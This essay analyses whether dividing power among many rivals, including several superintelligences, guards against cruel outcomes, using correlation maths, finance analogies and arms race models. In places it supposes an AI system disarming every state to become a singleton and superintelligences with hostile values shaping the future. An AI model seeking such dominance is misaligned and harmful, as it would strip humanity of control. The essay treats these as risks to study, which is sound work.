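# Correlated Values Among Competing Powers and the Limits of Diversification

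## Why many powers are thought safer than one

The variance argument for dividing power holds that an extreme outcome is less likely if many independent powers share control of the world than if one power holds it all, because the values of the many average out. Writers on advanced AI and the long-term future use this argument, or a similar one, to explain why they fear a single winner. Dividing power provides this protection only to the extent that the powers' values are independent. If arms races, scarcity or the survival of the most ruthless push all the rivals toward the same harsh values, a hundred powers can produce the outcome that one cruel ruler would have chosen, even if none of them conquers another.

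A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the word and has argued for having one. A singleton could be a government, such as a democratic world federation with no rivals, or something else, such as an AI system that had disarmed every state and company on Earth.

In a multipolar world, several independent powers each control a lasting share of resources. People have essentially always lived in such a world. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) points out that the United States did not control the whole world even after the Cold War. North Korea, with an economy of about $30 billion, deters intervention partly because it can threaten enormous damage in return.

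Deliberate suffering is suffering that an agent causes on purpose, as an end or as a means. Islamic State fighters, for example, filmed themselves burning victims alive and distributed the footage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) calls this kind of suffering "agential" and distinguishes it from incidental suffering, such as that of minds a civilisation exploits for large computations.

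### Many draws instead of one

Suppose that one candidate ruler in ten is cruel, and that nobody can tell which in advance. If one ruler controls the world, there is a 10% chance that the ruler is cruel. If ten rulers with independent values share power equally, the chance that all ten are cruel is one in ten billion, and the chance that six or more are cruel is about 0.015%. In general, if each power's values get a score with mean μ and variance σ², the average score of n equal and independent powers has mean μ and variance σ²/n, so it tends to fall closer to μ than a single power's score does.

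Dividing the world among more rulers changes the spread of outcomes, but on average 10% of the world still ends up under cruel rule. Division also raises the chance that at least one ruler is cruel, from 10% to 65%.

Whether dividing power helps depends on how harm grows with power. If a cruel ruler must dominate the world to do the worst things, or if neighbours can restrain him while he is small, dividing power helps a great deal. If suffering is proportional to the resources that cruel rulers hold, dividing power doesn't change the expected suffering, though someone who dreads the worst case may still prefer it. If a ruler needs only a small territory to cause a catastrophe, having more rulers makes a catastrophe more likely.

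Many people seem to find it obvious that many powers are safer than one, but the argument is hard to find written down, and there seems to be no canonical statement of it for values. The nearest published argument is about competence. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, pictures a society's capital as money that investment managers of varying ability divide among themselves and invest independently. With fewer managers, expected wealth stays the same but volatility rises, most of all when the managers' abilities differ widely. A dictatorship, for example, may get a leader like Lee Kuan Yew or one like Idi Amin. Sah argues that volatility is itself harmful because a society whose capital falls below some threshold may perform badly for many periods afterwards. A few years under a bad dictator can therefore do harm that long outlasts them. The worry is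 greater for cruelty than for incompetence, because a cruel singleton would have no rivals left to undo its choices.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* deals more directly with values. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a model to estimate how many people should share power if the future is to go nearly as well as it could. In the model, a fraction p of powerholders want to fill the universe with flourishing beings, a fraction q want the same distant resources for something incompatible, and the rest care little about those resources. While the group is so small that it may contain nobody from either of the first two camps, each added member usefully raises the chance of including someone from the first. Once the group is larger, the first camp can expect to secure p/(p + q) of the achievable value, and adding members only brings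 the actual share closer to that figure without raising it.

The model then adds "destroyers", any one of whom can bring the total to zero. If between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million people are destroyers, a range the author calls a wild guess, adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000 and hurts beyond that. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one actor could do so much damage alone. But torturing people is much easier than destroying the universe, since a torturer needs only a place to do it and neighbours who don't intervene.

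### Ruthless, indifferent and cruel

A power can have bad values in several ways, and evidence about rivalry often bears on only one of them. A ruthless power will use any means that works, however much it harms others. An indifferent power does not care whether others suffer. A cruel power wants others to suffer, either as an end in itself or as punishment it thinks they deserve.

The atrocities in King Leopold's Congo, which Althaus and co-authors attribute mainly to greed, show how much horror ruthlessness and indifference can cause even when cruelty plays a minor role. Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to treason they had not committed. The regime inflicted this suffering deliberately, but to the extent that it wanted confessions rather than pain, it had a reason to stop once it got them. A ruler who believes that the wicked deserve torment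 does not have that reason to stop.

Some people do hold such views. Althaus and co-authors surveyed 1,084 people and counted those who agreed that if hell did not exist we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever, separately chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for evil people, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. They made up 11–14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Agreeing in a survey is easier than acting, and presumably most of these people would be unwilling to create such a place. Still, the results make the one-in-ten pool in the arithmetic above more plausible than one would like.

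The torturer who wants a confession and the torturer who wants the torment itself have different final values, meaning the things an agent wants for their own sake rather than as a means. Althaus and co-authors argue that final values will matter more as technology improves, because accident and disease will cause less of the world's harm and the wishes of powerful agents will cause more.

Behaviour is a poor guide to final values, especially under competition. Fanatical regimes often reason soberly about weapons while remaining dogmatic about other things, so an observer who saw only the Soviet nuclear programme would have learned little about Soviet aims. Harsh conduct is not reliable evidence of harsh values either. During the Cold War the United States backed coups against elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile, in conflict with principles that most Americans professed. Rivalry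 had plainly changed American conduct, but that does not show whether it changed what Americans wanted. The distinction matters because a power can drop a harsh policy when the threat passes but has no reason to drop a harsh final value.

### Friends, enemies and the one per cent

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a version of the variance argument in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, which is how likely it is that one artificial superintelligence, rather than several, will shape the future. They suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about 10% of them will be friendly, by the law of large numbers, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is better off in that case. There may be enough friendly superintelligences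 to protect human interests, and even if there are not, humans might have some influence in a coalition, as small states do. They hold this view tentatively. Endless war among superintelligences could kill humanity as a bystander, and they accept that a single superintelligence would be safer if the risk of such war were high enough.

This argument is about human survival and does not extend to deliberate suffering. Humanity needs enough friendly powers to survive, and a large population will contain some. But a large population will probably also contain cruel powers, and humanity is safe from cruelty only if none of them is free to act. If each superintelligence independently has a one in a hundred chance of being cruel, the chance that a thousand of them include no cruel ones is about one in 23,000.

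*Resilience via fragmented power* argues that concentrated power is what makes existential catastrophe and the lock-in of bad values possible, and that even a malevolent AI is not a problem if it has little power. Althaus and co-authors roughly agree about the present world. By their estimate, only three authoritarian states, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, are clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and together these produce about 0.5% of world GDP. They disagree about the far future, where even 1% of the accessible universe under fanatical control could mean astronomical suffering, however good the average outcome.

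They also think such a world could last, because AI could let a regime crush all internal opposition, outsiders may not care enough to intervene, and defence may become much easier than attack. They cite a forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus that gives a 74% probability to transformative AI being multipolar, but this is a crowd's estimate of how AI will arrive and doesn't address whether a multipolar world would last.

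The variance argument depends on easy defence, which keeps the powers many but also stops them from policing one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* argues that where every actor is secure inside its own sphere, nobody can deter what happens inside anyone else's. It also lists strongly differing or opposed values as a risk factor in their own right, so the variety that is supposed to provide protection can itself make things worse.

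It is also unclear what the averaging is supposed to achieve. A mean makes sense for scores on one scale, such as from kind to cruel, but values in general do not sit on one scale. If ten powers each fill their territory with something you find worthless, the variety among them does not help you. It is hard to find a convincing account of why a mix of powers should please someone whose values none of them hold. Deliberate suffering is an easier case, because most ways of not sharing your values do not involve torturing anybody. Even so, happiness in one territory does not cancel torment in another. The total amount of torment matters, and the variance argument does not address it.

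*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) challenges this comparison with a cautiously optimistic view of a human who wins everything. It argues that people tend to become better in good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances there are. If that is right, a singleton's initial values need not be permanent. Forethought fears nearly the reverse, that a lone ruler would be surrounded by yes-men, with nobody able to disagree safely. It expects that going from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred would bring most of the benefit of argument among equals. Both views are guesses, since no human has ever been in this situation.

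### Where independence fails

The variance argument depends on the powers' values being independent draws. If their values were perfectly correlated, the outcome would vary as much with a hundred powers as with one. Sah assumes independence in his model. Forethought assumes that powerholders differ from each other about as much as two randomly selected living people, but concedes that in most scenarios of concentrated power they would be much more alike, particularly if a close-knit group such as the staff of one AI laboratory seized control.

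Correlated values can be good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, consider the possibility that future decision-makers will converge on accurate moral views and act on them. The post introduces Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise*, which offers powered flight as an analogy. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people set out to design them. Powers that had all converged on sound values would not need diversification. Correlation is harmful when something pulls them all toward harsh values, which can happen in three ways.

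Powers can develop similar values without any contact if they share a common cause, such as the same ideology, the same economic crisis or, for AI systems, the same training data. In the early 1940s, the Nazis controlled most of Europe, Stalin ruled the Soviet Union, Imperial Japan was waging a brutal war of conquest, and Mao's communists were gaining ground in China. This combination would be unlikely if the four powers' values were independent. But it does not alone show that they had a common cause, because these powers were also fighting and watching each other and could have influenced each other's values.

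The second possibility is adaptation, in which a power changes its conduct or values in response to its rivals. A state that builds a terrible weapon because its enemy is building one has adapted its conduct. It has adapted its values only if it comes to want something for its own sake that it did not want before. Adapted conduct ought to soften when the rivalry ends, but adapted values might not.

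Selection can spread traits without any power changing, because powers with certain traits gain more resources or survive more often. Althaus and co-authors list several advantages that fanatics may have in such a contest. They have fewer moral constraints, their threats are more believable, and they put more into weapons (full democracies spend about 40% less on their militaries than authoritarian regimes do). Fanatics also have real handicaps, since dogma slows science and intolerance damages alliances. Nazi Germany, for example, drove out many of the scientists who then helped to defeat it. On balance, Althaus and co-authors think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over the world.

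Strictly speaking, selection shifts the values of all the competing powers rather than linking one power's values to another's. For a forecaster, though, it works much like correlation, because nobody knows today whether cruelty will help or hinder a power in the long run, and the answer will be roughly the same for all the competitors.

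## Probability theory: how much protection correlated powers give

If powers' values are correlated, adding more powers gives only limited protection, and the limit is easy to calculate. Let ρ be the correlation between any two powers' values. It is 0 if the values vary independently and 1 if they always match.

Give each of n equal powers a score for the harshness of its values, with variance σ². The covariance of any two scores is then ρσ². The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and all the covariances. The n variances add up to nσ². There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different powers, whose covariances add up to n(n − 1)ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n and therefore divides its variance by n²:

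variance of the average = σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

If the powers are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of their average is σ²/n. The variance can also be written as σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not depend on n, so the variance never falls below ρσ². If ρ is 0.4, adding more powers can't remove more than 60% of the variance.

The effective number of actors is the number of independent powers that would give the same variance. Setting σ²/m equal to the formula above and solving for m gives

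effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians use the same correction. Five hundred married couples are a worse sample than a thousand strangers, because spouses tend to resemble each other in age, income and politics. The UN Statistics Division warns that variances in complex samples are often appreciably larger than the standard formulae for independent draws give. As the number of powers n grows, the effective number of independent powers approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a million powers count as no more than ten independent ones.

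Real powers are also unequal. If power i holds a share wᵢ of the world's resources, the variance of the weighted average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)Σwᵢ²], and the effective number is 1 divided by the expression in brackets. In a world with two superpowers that hold 40% each and ten small states that hold 2% each, the squared shares add up to 0.324, so these twelve powers count as about three even if their values are independent.

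### Ten powers with a common cause

The ten equal powers in the earlier example each have a 10% chance of being cruel. If a cruel power is scored 1 and any other power 0, the average score is the share of the world under cruel rule. If the powers are independent, the chance that at least half are cruel is 0.16%, or about one in 600.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the world turns harsh, perhaps because a global depression brings vengeful movements to power everywhere. In a harsh world each power has a 90% chance of being cruel. In a calm world the chance is 5.8%, which keeps each power's overall chance at 10%. (These numbers are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the real ones.)

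The chance that at least half the powers are cruel is 5.0%, about thirty times the earlier figure. Nearly all of it comes from the harsh world, where at least half are almost certain to be cruel. The chance that all ten are cruel rises from one in ten billion to 1.7%.

The correlation ρ is the variance that comes from not knowing which world you are in, 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.9 − 0.058)² ≈ 0.034, divided by the variance of a single power's score, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. This is about 0.37, which gives the ten powers an effective number of about 2.3. Adding powers hardly helps, since five with this correlation count as 2.0, a hundred count as 2.6, and no number of them can count as more than 2.7. Replacing the ten with the two superpowers and ten small states from above lowers the effective number to 1.7.

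*The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits* (Busse, Dacorogna and Kratz, 2013) applies the same model to an insurance company. Each policy is much more likely to have a loss in a crisis than in normal times, but within either state the losses are independent. The variance per policy therefore has one part that shrinks as the company sells more policies and another that never shrinks. In the paper's example, each exposure to the risk has a one-in-six chance of a loss in normal times and a one-in-two chance in a crisis. If crises never happen, going from one policy to 10,000 cuts the charge for risk in each premium from 3.23 to 0.04, on an expected loss of 10. If crises have a 1% chance, the charge is still 2.97 with 10,000 policies, and nearly all the benefit of diversifying comes from the first five policies.

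Correlation can also be negative, if powers define themselves against each other, but it can't be strongly negative in a large group, because ten powers cannot all be one another's opposites. The lowest possible correlation among ten equal powers is −1/9, which in the example would mean that there is always exactly one cruel power among the ten.

### Who should care about correlation

The expected share of the world under cruel rule is 10% whether one power rules or several do, and however correlated their values are. Someone who treats expected suffering as proportional to that share therefore has no reason to care about the correlation ρ.

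Correlation matters a great deal when protection depends on a threshold. Suppose that decent powers can restrain cruel ones as long as they hold more than half the world. Then restraint fails 0.16% of the time with ten independent powers and 5.0% of the time with ten that share the common cause. A single ruler is cruel 10% of the time, with nobody to restrain him. On this measure, ten correlated powers are still twice as safe as one, but ten independent powers are about sixty times as safe.

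Harm might grow smoothly, without a sharp threshold, but faster than the cruel share does, because a larger bloc meets less resistance. If harm grows with the square of the share, ten independent powers reduce expected harm to 19% of its level under a single ruler, while ten powers with the common cause reduce it only to 49%. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst case will prefer independence even if harm is proportional to the share.

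If a single cruel power is enough for a catastrophe, independence increases the risk. The common cause lowers the chance of at least one cruel power from 65% under independence to 48%, because it concentrates the cruel powers in a few harsh worlds and leaves more worlds with none. Both figures are much higher than the 10% chance that a single ruler would be cruel.

Dividing power can also increase the risk of catastrophe before reducing it. Suppose that each power independently has a 10% chance of being cruel, and that a catastrophe happens if cruel powers hold at least a third of the world. With one ruler, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. With two equal powers it is 19%, since either one is enough, and with three it is 27%. With ten it takes four cruel powers, and the chance falls to 1.3%. The rise in risk from one power to three is therefore a poor guide to the effect of dividing power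 further.

Insurers can face the same pattern. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review of research on losses so extreme they have no finite average, describes a "nondiversification trap". For some losses that are capped but still very heavy-tailed, pooling a few risks does harm even though pooling many would help, so insurers may prefer not to pool at all. In *The Limits of Diversification When Losses May Be Large*, Ibragimov and Walden discuss earlier results in which spreading extremely heavy-tailed risks raises the value at risk, the loss that only a chosen small percentage of cases exceed. They find similar results for a large class of capped losses.

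None of this requires correlation. It applies to cruelty if the harm from one cruel power could range from a massacre to something millions of times worse. The total harm would then depend mostly on the single worst power, and having more powers would mean more chances of getting an extremely harmful one. In that case, σ²/n is the wrong measure of the risk.

### A higher average is a different problem

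Competition could also make every power more likely to be cruel without making their values more correlated. Suppose it raises each power's chance of being cruel from 10% to 30%, while the ten powers remain independent. The table compares this world with the others. The last row shows expected harm, assuming that harm grows with the square of the share of powers that are cruel. It is scaled so that one ruler with a 10% chance of being cruel scores 100.

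| | One ruler, 10% | Ten independent, 10% | Ten with common cause, 10% | Ten independent, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share under cruel rule | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| At least one cruel | 10% | 65% | 48% | 97% |
| At least half cruel | 10% | 0.16% | 5.0% | 15% |
| All cruel | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 1.7% | 0.0006% |
| Effective number | 1 | 10 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Expected harm, if it grows with the square | 100 | 19 | 49 | 111 |

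The effective number in the last column is a perfect ten, yet that world is worse than the correlated one by every measure in the table except the chance that all ten are cruel. It is even slightly worse than a single ruler on the squared measure. Diversification is working exactly as it should there, and what it reliably delivers is a world in which roughly three powers in ten are cruel. So anyone who shows that rivalry makes powers harsher on average has found a problem for the defender of many powers, whether or not the powers' values are correlated. (The comparison is generous to the single ruler, who may have come through the same competition and be no gentler than the rest.)

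Adding more powers affects the two problems differently. If each power independently has a 30% chance of being cruel, going from ten powers to a hundred cuts the chance that at least half are cruel from 15% to about one in 45,000. With the common cause, that chance stays at 5.0% however many powers there are. More independent powers can therefore protect against a cruel majority when the average is bad, but only while each power's average chance of being cruel is below half. If competition pushed that chance to 60%, going from ten powers to a hundred would raise the chance that at least half are cruel from 83% to 98%.

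We can also calculate the correlation that comes from not knowing whether competition favours cruelty. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that it does, in which case each power has a 30% chance of being cruel, and that otherwise each has a 3.3% chance. The overall chance is again 10%, the correlation is about 0.15, and the effective number is 4.3. The calculation ignores time, so accounting for a ruthless minority that kept growing would require a model of selection.

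What one could do about the correlation depends on its source. If it comes from ignorance about competition, research might settle the question, but learning that the answer is 30% would not make the powers any less cruel. If it comes from a possible shock, such as a depression, one could try to prevent the shock or protect some powers from it.

### Mortgages that failed together

Actors can differ in calm times and still move together in a crisis, which statisticians call tail dependence. The ten powers with a common cause behave this way. In a calm world their values are independent, so an observer who had seen only calm decades would measure a correlation of zero. But if the observer then learns that one power is cruel, the chance that a second is cruel rises from 10% to 44%, because the harsh turn may have come. If the second is cruel too, the chance that a third is cruel rises to 84%.

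The mortgage securities that failed in 2007–08 are the best-known example of people overlooking this. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) explain in *The Devil is in the Tails* that a bank would pool many mortgages and sell claims on the repayments in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses and the middle one the next. The senior tranche, typically about 80% of the pool by value, lost nothing until a fifth of the pool had defaulted. That protection let it get the highest credit rating, AAA, even if the pool as a whole deserved only BBB.

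The ten-power arithmetic, applied to a pool of a hundred loans, shows how this can go wrong. Each loan has a 10% chance of default and, for simplicity, a default wipes out the whole loan. If defaults are independent, the chance that more than twenty loans fail is about 0.08%, and the senior tranche looks very safe. If the loans share the same common cause as the ten powers, the chance is 5%, even though the average loan is no riskier. *A Model of Shadow Banking* describes how financial firms pooled loans to sell bonds that seemed riskless, which left the firms more exposed to risks that hit all the loans at once. The firms and their investors discovered how exposed they were only when they realised that things could get worse than they had imagined.

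Before the crisis, many experts thought that spreading risk had made the financial system safer. Donnelly and Embrechts quote the International Monetary Fund's 2006 statement that dispersing credit risk among a broader and more diverse group of investors had made the system more resilient. This is close to the variance argument for many powers. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in 1992 that banks were ignoring the importance of correlation and the possibility that prices would fall. He also suggested that lenders who could sell their loans might stop checking borrowers properly, which did happen. This made mortgages riskier on average, so their tendency to fail together was not the only cause of the crisis.

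The Gaussian copula, a popular model for pricing these securities, made the correlation problem harder to see. A copula is a formula for how several uncertain quantities move together, separate from how each behaves alone. The common form of the Gaussian model treats each company's value as a combination of a shared market factor and chance specific to that company, and it uses the same correlation for every pair of companies. Donnelly and Embrechts compare it with another formula, the Gumbel copula, by drawing 5,000 pairs of values from each, with a correlation of about 0.7 in both samples. In the Gaussian sample, 43 pairs have both values more than two standard deviations above average, compared with 70 in the Gumbel sample. At three standard deviations, the counts are one and five. These last counts are small, but the mathematics supports the same conclusion. In the Gaussian model, the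 most extreme defaults become nearly independent, whereas real companies tend to default in clusters.

The same warning applies to ρ for powers. Suppose there is a 37% chance that all ten powers adopt one ideology, which has a 10% chance of being cruel, and that otherwise they choose their values independently. Each power's chance of being cruel is 10%, the correlation is 0.37 and the effective number is 2.3, as with the harsh turn. But the chance that all ten are cruel is 3.7%, compared with 1.7% under the harsh turn, while the chance that at least half are cruel is 3.8%, compared with 5.0%. The effective number correctly describes the spread of outcomes in both cases, but it doesn't determine how likely the worst outcome is.

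Some standard measures of risk don't capture rare, severe outcomes. With or without the harsh turn, at most two of the ten powers are cruel in about 93% of cases, so an analyst who checked only what happens nine times out of ten would find no difference. But the average number of cruel powers in the worst tenth of cases is 2.8 if they are independent and 5.7 if they share the cause. Busse and colleagues find the same in insurance. For a company with 10,000 policies, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crisis barely changes the loss that the company exceeds in 1% of cases. But if the company sets its charge by the average loss within that worst 1%, the charge is nearly nine times as high as it would be without crises.

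### Diversified banks and pluralist powers

The loans so far have been correlated through a common outside cause, but banks can also become correlated by diversifying. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) shows that a bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its risks, but that if many banks spread them in similar ways, the chance of several failing together can rise. In the model in *Diversification disasters* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2011), diversification that is best for each institution can be bad for society. The best outcome for society in this model has less risk sharing and a lower chance of massive collapse, though how much harm sharing does depends on how the losses are distributed.

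Suppose there are two banks and two independent pools of loans, with each pool worth $100 million. Each pool has an 8% chance of losing $60 million and a 2% chance of losing everything, and a bank fails if it loses $50 million or more. If each bank owns one pool, each has a 10% chance of failing, and both fail 1% of the time. Now suppose each bank owns half of both pools. A $60 million loss in one pool costs each bank only $30 million, which it survives. The banks fail if either pool loses everything or if both pools lose $60 million, which happens 4.6% of the time. Each bank is now less than half as likely to fail, but the two always fail together because they own the same loans, so the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 4.6%.

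Something similar could be true of values. If every power were a coalition of the same few political movements, each would probably be more moderate than a power ruled by one movement, but anything that turned one coalition cruel would be likely to turn the others too. If each power followed a different movement, each would be more dangerous, but they would be less likely to go wrong at the same time. So pluralism within powers and variety among them are separate goods, and increasing one can reduce the other. Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying in different ways from one another, but it's not obvious who could do that for states or AI systems.

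Whether the trade is worth making again depends on how harm adds up. Beale and colleagues give extra weight to joint failures because economic disruption tends to grow faster than the number of banks that fail at once. *Inefficient Diversification*, which models a similar conflict between banks and their depositors, finds that the rise in joint failures may be socially inefficient when depositors are risk-averse. The case for giving extra weight to several powers being cruel at once is that decent neighbours can restrain one cruel power but not seven. If defence is so easy that no power can restrain another, seven cruel powers are about seven times as bad as one, and a world of identical pluralist coalitions looks better than the banking analogy suggests.

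### Where values differ from investments

In *International Diversification Works (Eventually)*, Asness, Israelov and Liew (2011) accept that spreading money across countries does not protect investors from a sudden crash, since markets fall together. They argue that it protects them very well over longer periods, when economic growth matters more than short panics. They work for an investment firm, but their argument is reasonable, because an investor who can wait gets many draws over time as well as across countries. The values of competing powers may be drawn only once. If the powers are all cruel when technology makes their rule permanent, it does not help that their values would have drifted apart a century later. If nothing makes their rule permanent, the long-run argument may apply to powers too.

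Lenders also had far more evidence than anyone has about powers. They could study defaults on great numbers of loans, and many of them still misjudged how likely the loans were to default together. Modern history has had only a few dozen great powers, and their histories are intertwined, so nobody can measure how often powers turn harsh or how many do so at once. Correlation is also easy to overestimate, even in markets. In *When Diversification Fails*, Page and Panariello (2018) call the saying that all correlations go to 1 in a crisis an oversimplification and an exaggeration. A forecaster who assumed that every power would turn cruel together would be making a similar mistake.

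The largest difference is that powers respond to each other on purpose, whereas a homeowner does not become more careful with his mortgage out of horror at a neighbour's default. People who see cruelty in a rival sometimes commit more firmly to the opposite, as many countries did when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, three years after the defeat of Nazi Germany. They can also copy the rival's methods out of fear. Revulsion would lower ρ and copying would raise it, but we can't use probability theory to determine which effect is stronger.

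## Arms race models: how rivals come to act alike

Rivals can adopt the same harsh methods even if none of them wants a conflict. Political scientists explain this with the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a person can put bars on his windows without alarming his neighbors, but a state that builds a navy alarms other countries with coasts.

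Before the First World War, Britain wanted a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. That fleet could also seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade, so Germany had a reason to build one too. British leaders saw the German threat clearly but often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned that if the German fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

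Jervis also quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memo's author concluded that Britain should build, and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

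The dilemma is worst for states that a single mistake could destroy. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, so it could wait to see what other countries did. Austria was surrounded by strong powers, and its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the politics of the Italian states. Jervis concludes that, other things being equal, the dilemma is worse in a world of small states than in a world of large ones. He adds that states fear defeat more when the enemy's values are very different from their own. Both points count against the variance argument, because dividing the world among many small powers with very different values could make them more afraid of each other. Easy defence would help, since states that can survive a surprise attack do not have to strike first.

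### The parable of the tribes

*The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), Andrew Schmookler's book about power in human history, describes how one aggressive society could change all the others. Schmookler imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. They can all live in peace if every tribe chooses it. But if one sets out to conquer, it may destroy a neighbouring tribe and take its land, or conquer the tribe and absorb it. A threatened tribe may also flee to a remote and undesirable place, or defend itself, which means copying whatever weapons or organisation made the aggressor strong.

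Schmookler argues that the ways of power spread in all four cases. They spread even in withdrawal, when a tribe flees and keeps its way of life, because its old homeland becomes part of the aggressor's empire. Schmookler also argues that escape is only temporary, because powerful societies keep extending their reach.

One aggressor is enough to start the process, and the more independent tribes there are, the more likely one will be an aggressor. So having many independent powers could lead to the loss of their independence.

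Destruction and absorption are forms of selection, since the peaceful tribe disappears rather than changing. Arms race models describe imitation, which is a form of adaptation. The parable does not imply that societies become cruel in either case. Schmookler calls the process indifferent to human welfare rather than hostile to it, and he thinks it rules out some terrible ways of life, because a strong society needs some order and enough food for its people. He accepts that other things spread besides power, since people also choose to adopt antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty. Even conquest may change a society less than one would expect, and he concedes that wars among Europe's industrial powers and Soviet domination of Eastern Europe changed the cultures of the conquered rather little.

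In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz also argued that competition makes modern states alike, because those that fail to copy successful military practices fall behind. States also socialise one another, since a government that ignores diplomatic customs will struggle to find help when it needs it. When the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, Trotsky expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close the foreign ministry. But in 1922 the Soviet government sent a conventional diplomat to a conference in Genoa to make deals with capitalist states.

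The Bolsheviks still wanted the end of capitalism. Waltz thought that states copy their rivals' practices even when those practices conflict with their own ideologies. If he is right, we should expect competing powers to be more alike in conduct than in belief.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described this kind of copying with a pair of equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains that each country's arms grow in response to its rival's arms, shrink under the burden of its own, and get a constant push from its grievances. If the two countries react equally strongly and tire equally easily, the equations are

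x′ = ky − ax + g₁

y′ = kx − ay + g₂

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and x′ and y′ are the rates at which those levels change. For each country, k is how strongly it reacts to the other and a is its fatigue. Their grievances are g₁ and g₂.

At equilibrium both rates of change are zero. Subtracting one equation from the other then gives the gap between the countries, and adding them gives the total:

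x − y = (g₁ − g₂)/(a + k)

x + y = (g₁ + g₂)/(a − k)

A stronger reaction shrinks the gap and raises the total. Suppose that a is 1, g₁ is 3 and g₂ is 1. If the countries ignore each other, so that k is 0, they settle at levels of 3 and 1. If k is 0.8, they settle at about 10.6 and 9.4. Both are then much more heavily armed and more alike, because the first country has only 12% more arms than the second instead of three times as many. Most of this likeness comes from the rise in the total, since the gap falls only from 2 to 1.1.

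If k is greater than a, the countries' arms grow exponentially while the gap between them stays small. Richardson thought such a race could lead to war, though Smith notes it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

Solving the equations gives x = (ag₁ + kg₂)/(a² − k²), and y is the same with the grievances swapped, so each country's arms depend on both countries' grievances. If the grievances are independent draws with the same variance, the correlation between the two countries' arms levels is 2ak/(a² + k²). The table uses a = 1 and calculates the arms levels with g₁ = 3 and g₂ = 1.

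| Strength of reaction (k) | Levels of arms | Correlation | Effective number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 and 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 and 1.7 | 0.38 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 and 3.3 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 10.6 and 9.4 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

So two countries that began with independent grievances can end up providing barely more diversification than one. An arms race of this kind raises the average and the correlation together, although the arithmetic of diversification presented them as separate problems.

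Adding rivals can make things worse. Smith notes that among three countries, every pair may be stable on its own while the three together are not. With a at 1 and k at 0.6, two rivals settle down. If a third joins and each reacts to both of the others, the total reaction is 1.2, which is more than the fatigue, and all three arm without limit. (A country could of course divide its attention among its rivals rather than reacting to each at full strength.)

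Richardson left open what x and y measure, so all of this applies whether they stand for warships, military spending or hostility. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* present feelings such as fear as the basis of the model. But hostility that disappears when the enemy disarms is not a final value. Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and the statistical evidence that real states follow them is weak.

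Rivals don't always copy each other. Smith mentions the race between castle design and siege engines, in which each side's progress forced the other to build something different. He also reports an argument that when one power dominates a technology, its weaker rivals have a reason to turn to other methods, such as terrorism. A terrorist group and the army hunting it may become equally ruthless while using different weapons, so comparing their weapons wouldn't reveal the similarity.

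### Cutting corners to win

Unlike Richardson's model, in which countries react to each other with no end point, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with a winner. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so a team can make up for low skill by choosing less safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

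Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

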